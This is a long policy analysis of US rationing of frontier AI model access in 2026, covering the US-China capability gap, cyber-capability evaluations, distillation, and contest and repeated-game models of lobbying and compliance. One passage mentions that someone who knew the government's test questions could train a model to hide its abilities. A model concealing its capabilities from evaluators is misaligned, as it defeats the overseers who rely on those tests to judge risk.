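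Percentages are less informative, because a 3% difference in a score could represent a week of work or a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. In April, Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October.

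Measurements up to October showed little sign of a compounding lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, and the lags in the table fall within that range. AISI had put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and its figure had since narrowed. Epoch's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from a different test, so it does not show that the gap widened again.

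More recent scores fit the compounding view better. In January 2026, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the leader on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Huxiu reported that by 8 December, M4, from the Chinese company MiniMax, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index that gives more weight to unpublished questions and long, complex tasks. But the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

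A compounding lead would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. One month is also a short time to judge companies that release a major model only every few months. A widening gap among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be stronger evidence of a compounding lead, because all three can buy advanced chips.

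### When a few months make a large difference

Average scores can hide abilities that only the leading models have. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had overtaken GLM-5.2 as the best at hacking among models due for open release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

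For an organisation that needs this ability, a slightly weaker model may be no substitute. This is good evidence that a small lead can bring nearly all the gains in a narrow field, at least for a while.

It is much weaker evidence of a decisive military advantage. The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that can take over such a network may still fail against a well-guarded military one, and taking over one network is far from controlling a rival state.

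According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in April that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. But several countries could have such AI at once. To win permanently, the first would have to use its head start to disable the others or cut off their means of catching up. Leicht predicts that a government will use its best models to extend its lead, which is how this might happen. The published tests do not measure whether a lead can be used this way, so the claim remains a forecast.

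Models that trail the leader also become dangerous quickly. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could identify flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Restricting access to the best American model would not have prevented this.

### What an excluded company can use instead

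Exclusion costs a company the difference in value between the best model and the best substitute it can get. If a bank would gain $100 million from the best model and $80 million from an open-weight one, access to the best model is worth $20 million to it. If the open-weight model can't do the job at all, access is worth the full $100 million. A company's incentive to contest a rationing scheme therefore depends on its needs as well as on how powerful the best model is.

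Open-weight models are the easiest substitute to use, and the White House planned to exempt the cheaper ones from vetting. They used to cost much less than closed models of similar ability. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with either of two Claude models, and estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By December this advantage had shrunk or reversed. In tests that Huxiu reported, the Chinese GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 15 points higher for $1.01. A company that switched to save money might now pay more for a weaker model.

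Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had done this with Claude, collecting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. The figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when Chinese competitors face tighter restrictions, and they don't measure how much Alibaba's models improved as a result.

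A company cannot copy everything this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the model's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that public versions of American models refuse many requests about cyberattacks, so their answers contain little of this skill to copy. If that is right, withholding the most dangerous abilities from the public also keeps them from followers, and the organisations on a list keep their advantage for longer.

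tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI abilities into those it develops at home and those it derives from the United States, through means such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models for research. In their LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, they consider what would happen to the gap between the two countries if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on copying would slow down too, because it would have less to copy, while one with its own chips, staff and data would catch up.

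Other countries have good reason to build or find a supply of AI models that Washington cannot cut off, since the June export controls required a licence for every foreign user. China has gone furthest. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so China would still be competitive if one or two failed. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For countries without strong developers, a Chinese open-weight model is the most obvious fallback, because they can keep a copy whatever Washington or Beijing later decides.

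This supply is less secure than it was in the summer. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the US government and American developers were clamping down on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Restrictions on chips and distillation make the substitutes worse. As a side effect, they raise the value of a place on an American list and give those left off it more reason to fight.

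### What a two-month delay costs

Dean Ball's argument that every week of delay cuts into a developer's income depends on the developer's lead being temporary. Ball added, in the passage Willison reproduced, that companies are building data centres expecting to sell to the whole world. He wrote that nobody spends $100 billion on a data centre to serve "whatever 100 companies" the government will allow. On this view, permission to sell only to a short list of customers is not much better for a developer than a complete delay.

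Suppose a new model earns its developer $1 billion a month until a competitor matches it after six months. The lead is worth $6 billion. If the government holds the model back for two months and the competitor still arrives on the same date, the developer loses $2 billion, or a third. The developer loses a larger share if the earliest months are the most profitable. For example, if the monthly profit falls steadily to zero over the six months, the same delay eliminates about 56% of the total profit.

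A delay costs the leading developer less if its competitor has to wait too. If a rule makes every developer wait two months after its model is ready, the leader keeps the same lead and only receives its income later. A company that relies on distillation cannot start copying a model until it can use it, so delaying the leader's release partly delays that company as well. An American competitor with its own research can continue that work during the delay.

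Suppose the lead is permanent. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 billion a month forever is worth about $126 billion today. If a two-month delay only postpones that income, it reduces the value by only 1.6%, again about $2 billion. So believing the lead is permanent does not by itself give the developer more reason to fight the delay.

That changes if the delay could decide who gets the permanent lead. A 10% chance of losing that lead to a competitor would cost the developer about $12 billion more, and even a 2% chance would cost more than the delay itself. Believing the race is winner-take-all makes companies fight harder mainly when they think it is close enough for a few weeks to decide. A developer far ahead or far behind would have less reason to care about a delay.

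The measurements support a more modest version of premise 1. The best model gives a large advantage in some kinds of work, and followers have usually taken four to eight months to catch up. Neither training costs nor user data appear to make that advantage permanent. AI-driven research might, and the widening gap in scores in late 2026 is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it isn't yet clear how much of the widening came from AI-driven research and how much from the chip shortage. Nobody has shown that a model gives its owner a decisive military advantage, although officials may act on the belief that one will.

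A short lead is still worth a lot. In the six-month example, the 13 days that OpenAI waited to release GPT-5.6 widely would cost about 7% of the lead's value, or more than $400 million, before counting sales to its preview partners. A lobbying campaign with a one in ten chance of preventing a two-month delay would be worth up to $200 million to the developer.

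## When a larger prize weakens a scheme, and when it does not

The $200 million figure for a lobbying campaign was based on the developer having a one-in-ten chance of success whatever anyone else did. In practice, the chance is lower if a competitor spends heavily to keep the delay in place or officials defend it well, and the campaign may then not be worth running. Whether a larger prize makes rationing less stable therefore depends on how both sides respond to it.

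Economists study this with contest models, in which parties spend money or effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, traces these models to Gordon Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger's of 1974. According to Econlib, Krueger reached the idea independently while studying poor countries whose governments regulated business heavily. The simplest model bears on premise 4, that contestants spend more as the prize grows. Models with a defender or repeated dealings bear on premise 5, that the forces holding a scheme in place do not keep up.

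### Spending rises with the prize

Suppose n companies compete for one place on a government list, and the place is worth V to each of them. In Tullock's model, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the losers do not get their money back. A company that spends $30 million of a $100 million total has a 30% chance.

If one company spends x to compete for a prize worth V and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. Spending another dollar raises its expected profit as long as VY/(x + Y)² is greater than 1. If all n companies spend the same amount, that quantity equals 1 when each spends (n − 1)V/n². With five companies and a prize of $1 billion, each spends $160 million, for a total of $800 million. Doubling V doubles the spending, so premise 4 holds exactly in this model.

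Spending can even rise faster than the prize, because a larger prize attracts more contestants. Suppose each company could earn $40 million by putting the same effort into its ordinary business. Five companies will enter a contest for $1 billion, since each can also expect a profit of $40 million from the contest. If the prize grows to $4 billion, ten will enter, and total spending will rise from $800 million to $3.6 billion.

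Companies with little at stake may not compete for a place. If two companies each value the place at $100 million, a third that values it at less than $50 million does best to spend nothing, because the other two's spending makes winning too expensive. So a small start-up may accept exclusion while a large bank fights it.

These figures depend on how officials choose. Under Tullock's rule, the biggest spender can lose. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, assumed instead that the biggest spender always wins. Each company then has to vary its spending unpredictably, because a rival that knew the sum could win by spending slightly more. On average, the companies together spend the entire value of the prize, even if there are only two of them. Under Tullock's rule, two companies would together spend half of it.

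Officials may also divide the prize instead of giving it all to one company. Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, point out that a Tullock contest can also describe this case, where each contestant's share of the spending determines its share of the prize. If a government divided scarce computing power among approved users this way, those users would have the same reason to spend as if they were competing for a single place.

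In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger estimated that government controls in India created gains worth 7.3% of national income in 1964, mostly through import licences. In Turkey, import licences alone were worth about 15% of national output in 1968. Where officials chose who got a licence, businesses travelled or moved to the capital, bribed officials, hired officials' relatives, or gave retired officials jobs. Businesses still competed when governments used a published formula. If licences were allotted in proportion to factory capacity, they had a reason to build capacity they did not need.

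But Krueger measured only the value of the licences. She inferred what businesses spent to get them, arguing that it would be surprising if nobody competed for "prizes that large". Where researchers have measured political spending, it is often tiny compared with the prize. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006) quotes an example from the economics writer Tim Harford. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that $192,000 in contributions from the American sugar industry in 1985 decided a vote in the House of Representatives that was worth more than $5 billion in subsidies over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar contributed.

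The model can fit such small sums if we assume that spending has little effect on the odds. Tullock's general version includes a number for the strength of this effect, which is 1 in the examples above. If it is 0.01, five companies competing for $1 billion spend only $8 million in total, and their spending still doubles when the prize doubles. But this assumption does not explain the sugar vote. If Stratmann is right, a small sum had a very large effect there, so it is puzzling that neither the industry nor its opponents spent more.

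Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, doubt that campaign contributions have much effect. Only one in four of the earlier studies they reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes, and they found little relationship between contributions and votes after controlling for unmeasured differences among legislators and their constituents. They also found that contributions had not risen as a share of the American economy in over 100 years, and had probably fallen. Federal spending grew much faster than the economy over that period, so contributions did not keep pace with what the government could give. Companies that want access to an AI model can also hire lobbyists and lawyers, but this evidence adds to the doubt that spending rises in proportion to the prize.

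### When the defender's stake grows too

Premise 4 concerns how hard people fight, but a harder fight does not necessarily make the scheme more likely to lose. Suppose one company, the attacker, values overturning a scheme at A, and another, the defender, values keeping it at D. Each side's chance of winning is again its share of the total spending. Each spends until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, at which point the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is A to D. The attacker therefore wins with probability A/(A + D).

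If A is $100 million and D is $50 million, the attacker spends about $22 million, the defender spends about $11 million, and the attacker wins two times in three. Suppose a more powerful model makes both stakes ten times as large. The two sides then spend about $222 million and $111 million, but the attacker still wins two times in three, so a larger prize alone does not make the scheme more likely to fall.

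This assumes that the attacker pays only for its campaign. A fixed cost can still determine whether the attacker fights, just as it determined whether the bank lobbied. If contesting the scheme also costs the attacker $60 million in lost goodwill, it will fight only when the stakes are larger, because its expected gain is then about $444 million, compared with about $44 million when they are smaller.

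The result also depends on the assumption that only the ratio of spending matters. Corchón describes an alternative, proposed by Che and Gale, in which the odds depend on the difference in spending. Suppose each side starts with a 50% chance of winning, and each $1 million by which one side outspends the other raises that side's chance by 1.25 percentage points. If A is $10 million and D is $5 million, neither side spends anything, because $1 million would buy the attacker an expected gain of only $125,000. If A is $100 million and D is $50 million, the attacker spends $40 million and is certain to win. The defender spends nothing, because it would recover only $625,000 for each $1 million it spent.

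Under this rule, multiplying both stakes by ten destabilises the scheme. Multiplying them by ten again makes it worthwhile for the defender to fight back, so the attacker is no longer certain to win. Corchón objects that the odds under such rules depend on the units used to measure spending, such as dollars or cents. That is a theoretical reason to prefer the ratio rule, but it isn't evidence about how officials respond to pressure.

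A more powerful model may also raise one side's stake much more than the other's. If the attacker's stake A rises from $100 million to $1 billion while the defender's stake D stays at $50 million, the attacker's chance of winning under the ratio rule rises from 67% to 95%. The defender also cuts its spending from about $11 million to about $2 million, because it is now so unlikely to win. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti 1999) shows that, in general, the weaker side spends less when the stronger side's stake grows, but both sides spend more when the weaker side's stake grows.

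### When the defence stays the same size

Officials often cannot increase their effort when a model becomes more valuable. An agency may have a budget Congress set the year before, few staff who understand the technology, and penalties that a statute fixed long ago.

Let d be the fixed effort, in dollars, put into defending the scheme. An attacker that would gain V by overturning the scheme does best to spend √(dV) − d if V is larger than d, and nothing otherwise. If it attacks, it wins with probability 1 − √(d/V).

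If d is $10 million, no one attacks the scheme while the prize is worth less than that. At $40 million, the attacker has an even chance of winning, and at $1 billion it wins nine times in ten. The original argument holds here, because a larger prize first makes an attack worthwhile and then makes it more likely to succeed.

| Attacker's gain from winning | The defence | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Attacker's chance |
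|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Defender has $50m at stake | $22m | $11m | 67% |
| $1bn | Defender has $500m at stake | $222m | $111m | 67% |
| $1bn | Defender has $50m at stake | $45m | $2m | 95% |
| $40m | Fixed at $10m | $10m | $10m | 50% |
| $1bn | Fixed at $10m | $90m | $10m | 90% |

Strengthening the defence may not offset a larger prize. The attacker's chance depends on the ratio of the defence, d, to the prize, V, so when the prize rises from $40 million to $1 billion, the defence has to grow from $10 million to $250 million to keep that chance at 50%. If officials only quadruple the defence, to $40 million, the attacker's chance rises to 80%.

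The short-staffed federal offices in charge in mid-2026 looked a lot like a fixed defence. But a legal rule can sometimes do the work of a large staff. For example, the June executive order has a clause that stops companies from enforcing the order in court. The clause rules out one way to challenge the scheme, with almost no effort from officials, however valuable access becomes. Companies can still lobby or sue under other laws.

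The companies already on a list could also defend the scheme more strongly as the prize grows, because the more valuable the model is, the more they lose if everyone gets it. But they would find it difficult to act together. Suppose that 100 listed companies would each lose $5 million if the government opened access to all, and that one excluded company would gain $50 million. Together, the listed companies have $500 million at stake. If they acted as one, the excluded company would have only a 9% chance of winning.

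But every listed company benefits from the defence whether or not it helps pay for it, so each would rather leave the cost to the others. Corchón shows that if each extra unit of effort costs a company the same, the group's total effort does not depend on how many members it has. The 100 companies would put up the same defence as a single company with $5 million at stake, and the excluded company would have a 91% chance of winning. A company seeking a place only for itself does not have this problem, because it keeps everything it gains.

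A large group does better if each extra unit of effort is harder for a company than the last. A hundred chief executives can each make one phone call to an official more easily than one chief executive can make a hundred. In that case, a larger group makes more effort in total, although each member makes less. A trade association that can require its members to contribute would also help. Free-riding weakens the defence, but no more so when the prize is larger. If all the stakes in the example were ten times as large, the excluded company's chance would still be 91%.

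### When coalitions can reopen the list

Unlike the contests above, which end when somebody wins, a government list may have no end point. Lutnick kept the right to change his list for Mythos 5 at any time.

Suppose three companies have to share access worth $100 million, and officials will adopt any division that two of the three support. The first division is (50, 50, 0), which gives $50 million each to companies 1 and 2 and nothing to company 3. Company 3 proposes (60, 0, 40), and company 1 agrees because it gains $10 million. Company 2 now has nothing, so it proposes (0, 50, 50), which is better for company 3 as well. Company 1 then proposes (40, 60, 0), and company 2 agrees because it gains $10 million. Company 3 can then propose (60, 0, 40) again, which companies 1 and 3 both prefer. The last three divisions can replace one another forever, with two companies better off at every step.

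No other division would end the process, because under any division at least one company gets something, and the other two can agree to take it and share it. This happens whether the access is worth $100 or $100 billion, so the cycle by itself does not support the claim that larger prizes make schemes less stable.

Governments do not usually change their decisions every week, as the title of Tullock's essay *Why So Much Stability* implies. One possible reason is that someone controls which proposals are considered. If a cabinet secretary refuses to look at new lists, the cycle stops. Companies may also be wary of joining a partner that has just abandoned another company. Officials can sometimes satisfy everyone by adding names to the list, but this is harder when computing power is short or when a company values its place mainly because its competitors don't have one.

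The cost of reopening a decision can also stop the cycle. If officials have settled on (50, 50, 0), two companies that form a new coalition can gain at most $50 million between them, all of it from the third. If reopening the decision costs each of them more than $25 million in fees and lost goodwill, they cannot both profit. A smaller cost, about $17 million each, is enough to protect an equal division, because the challengers could take only $33 million from the third company.

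The size of the prize matters here. If access becomes worth $1 billion and officials divide it (500, 500, 0), in millions of dollars, reopening the decision has to cost each challenger more than $250 million to deter them. A cost of $30 million would have protected the old division but is far too small to protect the new one.

### When compliance has to last

Much of the rationing in 2026 depended on companies cooperating voluntarily. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without a legal order, and Anthropic waited before expanding access to Mythos. A company in this position has to consider how the government will treat it in future, and an analysis of a single contest leaves that out.

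Suppose a developer decides each month whether to comply with the government's wishes. It earns c a month by complying. If it defects, for example by launching a model without waiting for officials, it earns g, which is more than c, in the first month. The government then punishes it, and from then on it earns only p a month, which is less than c. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar next month is worth to the developer today. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now.

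Complying forever is worth c/(1 − δ), while defecting is worth g + δp/(1 − δ). The company therefore complies if its discount factor δ is at least (g − c)/(g − p). With c = 4, g = 10 and p = 1, in millions of dollars, the threshold is 6/9, or two thirds. If a more powerful model makes all three amounts ten times as large, the threshold is still two thirds (60/90), because the gain from defecting and the loss from punishment grow in the same proportion.

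Economists found a similar result when studying companies that keep their prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows that in a simple market the threshold depends on the number of competitors but not on the market's size. With more competitors, each has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others, so the threshold rises from one half for two companies to two thirds for three and three quarters for four. If the leading AI developers relied on one another to hold back a dangerous model, each new company that caught up would make their restraint harder to maintain.

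A threshold of two thirds is still very low. A company would fall below it only if it faced an interest rate of more than 50% a month, so ordinary impatience is unlikely to end compliance. Doubt about whether the scheme will last could end it more easily. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance each month that the scheme will lapse and officials will forget who defected, a dollar next month that depends on its record of compliance is worth at most 60 cents today, and the company defects. Improvised schemes are vulnerable because people who expect a scheme to disappear soon have less reason to respect it now.

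Laboratory evidence supports this reasoning. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* reports an experiment in which volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round, chance decided whether the same pair would play again. The prospect of further rounds made the volunteers significantly less likely to cheat, and the size of the effect was close to what the theory predicts.

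The punishment also has to be credible. As Ivaldi and colleagues point out, the offender must lose enough from it, and carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest. A government that uses the offender's models may find the second condition hard to meet. If punishing a developer would deprive officials of a tool they depend on, the developer may doubt that they will do it.

### When defection could win a lasting lead

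Now suppose that defecting gives the developer a 30% chance of a lead worth 20 a month, which the government can never take away. If the gamble fails, the developer gets the usual punishment and earns 1 a month. A developer that defects therefore earns 10 in the first month and an average of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 in each later month, compared with 4 a month for complying, so it defects whatever its discount factor.

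Companies that care more about the future have a stronger incentive to defect here, because a patient company puts more value on a lead that lasts. Defecting is worth 8.7 more than complying at a discount factor of 0.5 and 30.3 more at 0.9. The usual advice for encouraging cooperation, which is to make people care more about the future, would therefore make this scheme weaker.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of conflict over time. The more the parties valued the future, the more they lost through fighting. The losses also increased with the parties' initial resources and with the effectiveness of conflict, so larger stakes can do harm in this model too.

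In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested a related case in the laboratory. Two players repeatedly divide a resource. If one rejects the other's offer, both pay a cost and a lottery gives the whole resource to one of them. Both know that one player's odds in the lottery will later improve. That player could promise not to take advantage of the better odds, but would have no reason to keep the promise once the odds had changed, which is known as a commitment problem. The more likely the game was to continue, the more often players ended up in the lottery, especially once they had some experience.

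A company left off a list could be in the same position as the player who expects to become weaker. If it thinks early access will keep making its competitor stronger, a promise of fair treatment next year is worth little, and the company does better to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

Compliance fails more easily when the developer has a better chance of winning the lead. In the example, no amount of patience sustains compliance once the chance of a permanent lead passes about 16%. At 10%, the developer still complies if its discount factor is at least about 0.85. Harsher punishment also helps. With a 30% chance of a lead, the developer can have reason to comply if failure leaves it losing 5 a month instead of earning 1, provided its discount factor is at least 0.8. But a company can escape continuing losses by closing down, which limits how harsh a government can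 make the punishment.

The assumption that the government can never take away a developer's lead is a strong one. Followers have usually caught up with the best models in four to eight months, and a developer that pulled permanently ahead might still be subject to the law. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its models down, and it did. An American company's lead would be safe from the government only if the company were so powerful that the government could not act against it, or so useful that the government would not want to. The assumption is more plausible for a developer in another country, where American penalties have less force.

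Developers may find it hard to hold back even when no permanent lead is at stake. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft, models two equally capable AI laboratories and shows that neither will hold back if they interact only once. In the model, a little extra training costs almost nothing, and even a slight lead is worth having. This single-round result does not rule out restraint that depends on the threat of later punishment.

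### The condition the argument needs

A larger prize does not make a rationing scheme less stable if the stakes, the defence and the penalties all grow with it. It weakens the scheme only if the defence does not keep up with the prize, or if defection may win a lead that puts the defector beyond the reach of later punishment. The defence includes everything that discourages a challenge, such as officials' effort, legal penalties, the loss of goodwill and the difficulty of reopening a decision.

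The first possibility is premise 5 of the original argument. The second is an alternative that could make a scheme fail even if officials matched every increase in the prize with more staff and heavier penalties.

A scheme with a weak defence deteriorates gradually as the prize grows, and officials may notice if challenges become more frequent and better funded. The chance of a lasting lead could end compliance much more suddenly. In the example, a patient developer complies when it thinks its chance of a permanent lead is 10% and defects when it thinks the chance is 20%, even if the government's penalties have not changed. Officials would have little warning, because the change would be in what the developer believes about its own unreleased models.

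## Lobbying for a place on the list and over the rules

Companies left off a government list can ask officials to add them, as a bank does when it requests early access to a model. Granting such a request would keep the list in place. Companies can also press officials to change or abolish the list, and a trade association that wants the government to stop keeping lists is trying to end the scheme.

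Contest models predict that companies will lobby heavily for places on the list and little over the rules, because a company can free-ride on a competitor's campaign for looser rules but has to seek its own place. The public record of 2026 seems to show the opposite, probably because companies ask for places in private and argue about rules in open letters.

### The trusted partner programme

The June executive order's only guidance on choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early is a statement of purpose. According to the Federal Register, the early access is meant "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Critical infrastructure suggests power companies, hospitals and banks, but "secure innovation" could cover almost any company with a use for AI. The order contains no application procedure, deadline for an answer or means of appeal.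 The Information found that people outside the administration had little understanding of how the programme worked.

It is also unclear who runs the framework. Officially, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead its design. BGR noticed that the signed order, unlike the May draft, includes the commerce secretary among the officials they must consult. But Schwartz and Palazzolo reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director hosted when the White House went over the finished framework with companies on 4 August.

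CNBC had described another arrangement in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One of its sources said a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury. CNBC also reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partners. A White House official repeated to CNBC the denial that the government approves releases. Anthropic's December terms for Mythos 5.2 don't mention government approval of partners, so either officials dropped the plan or they give their approval out of public view.

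A company that wants a place on the list may therefore have to approach several federal offices as well as the developer. A large bank with a Washington staff can do that, but a regional water company probably can't, even though it may need the protection more.

Foreign organisations have had the least certain access. The government removed some non-American companies from OpenAI's proposed list in June, and in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The reason given was that "they're American companies". The British institute had tested a Chinese model jointly with its American counterpart two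 months earlier, so a lack of British expertise is unlikely to be the reason.

### Who got to read the rules

Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits. A White House official told Politico that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. Officials presented the finished version on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, names Meta and Nvidia among the others present and writes that the companies in attendance agreed to the arrangement. According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft also knows the details.

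According to details leaked to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its employees' access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

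A developer that knows this can schedule the government's review for the last month of its own safety testing and lose no time. One that learns of the procedure only when its model is ready may have to wait another 30 days, which would cost it $1 billion if its lead is worth $1 billion a month, as in the earlier example. Companies in the room could also ask officials what the undefined terms meant, and the three that edited the draft may have influenced those terms.

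Most small developers don't face this disadvantage yet. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and a company outside it doesn't have to lock its staff out of its own model for a month. The disadvantage becomes serious when a small developer catches up with the leaders and needs to know whether the framework now applies to it. Losing customers may be a more immediate problem. Nolan reports that some smaller and open-source developers worry that buyers will prefer models they regard as "government-approved".

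*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) describes how established firms can gain influence even over honest officials. In its model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that may do harm. The firms know how good each product would be, but the regulator does not. One firm will win the whole market. An entrant earns nothing without approval, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, even if its product is harmful, and the regulator learns little from its advice. The incumbent already has a profitable business to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market and earn more there. The regulator can therefore trust the incumbent when it recommends approval.

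But the incumbent also advises against good technologies that would benefit someone else. If five firms, including the incumbent, are equally likely to have the best product, the incumbent will win only one time in five. A regulator so afraid of harm that it approves only on the incumbent's advice will therefore approve the technology at most 20% of the time, or at most 10% with ten firms. Callander and Li give the example of the radio company RCA, whose untestable warnings about interference in the 1930s helped delay FM broadcasting for well over a decade.

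Callander and Li's model fits AI only in part. It excludes cases in which firms can give the regulator hard evidence, but the Commerce Department's testing centre can get such evidence by running an AI system and observing what it does. Their model applies better to questions that testing can't answer, such as how long a review should last or what counts as a national security risk. The government consulted a few large companies on those questions.

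### The campaign to publish the framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to President Trump, asking him to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for national security, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it. They also wrote that Congress needed the framework to draft its own rules.

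Support came from both left and right. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute alongside consumer groups such as Public Citizen. R Street's Adam Thierer had already accused the administration of "concocting" a de facto licensing regime behind closed doors. None of the leading AI developers signed. Smaller developers, which had the most to gain from publication, left the public campaign largely to advocacy groups. They may have feared annoying officials whose approval they might need later, or may have preferred to let others do the work.

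The administration's defenders justified the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction weakens the security argument, because a spy who knew the test questions could train a model to hide its abilities, but would probably gain little from knowing how a hospital applies for access.

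Members of Congress took up the complaint too. In August, five Democratic senators objected to opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for disclosure.

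### An exemption for open models

Technology companies fared better on open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 of them, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir, urged policymakers not to restrict such models (Rigsby, *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*). Microsoft told EconoTimes that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (*Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). On 4 August, Axios reported that the framework excluded open models and expressly did not restrict them after their release.

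The timing suggests successful lobbying over the rules, and three of the signatories, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, were also among the few companies that officials briefed. But officials also had a practical reason to exempt open models, because a scheme that selects early customers can't do much about a model that anyone will soon be able to download. Telling these explanations apart would require the drafts from before 24 July. If those drafts already contained the exemption, the letter did not cause it.

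The exemption for open models may not last. The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to them. Some developers of open models also disliked being left out, because they thought it would push customers towards closed competitors whose models had undergone an official review.

### The split among Trump's allies

The dispute over access became public in late June, after the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote on X that Trump had chosen a year earlier to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and that the country would depart from that strategy "at our peril". In July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, he added that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". He argued that restrictions would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones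 free to catch up.

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", because investors would pay less for AI companies if the government could delay their most valuable products. This loss in value can exceed the cost of any one delay. If a company worth $500 billion loses 1% of its value because investors expect repeated delays, its investors lose $5 billion, compared with the $2 billion that a two-month delay cost the developer in the earlier example.

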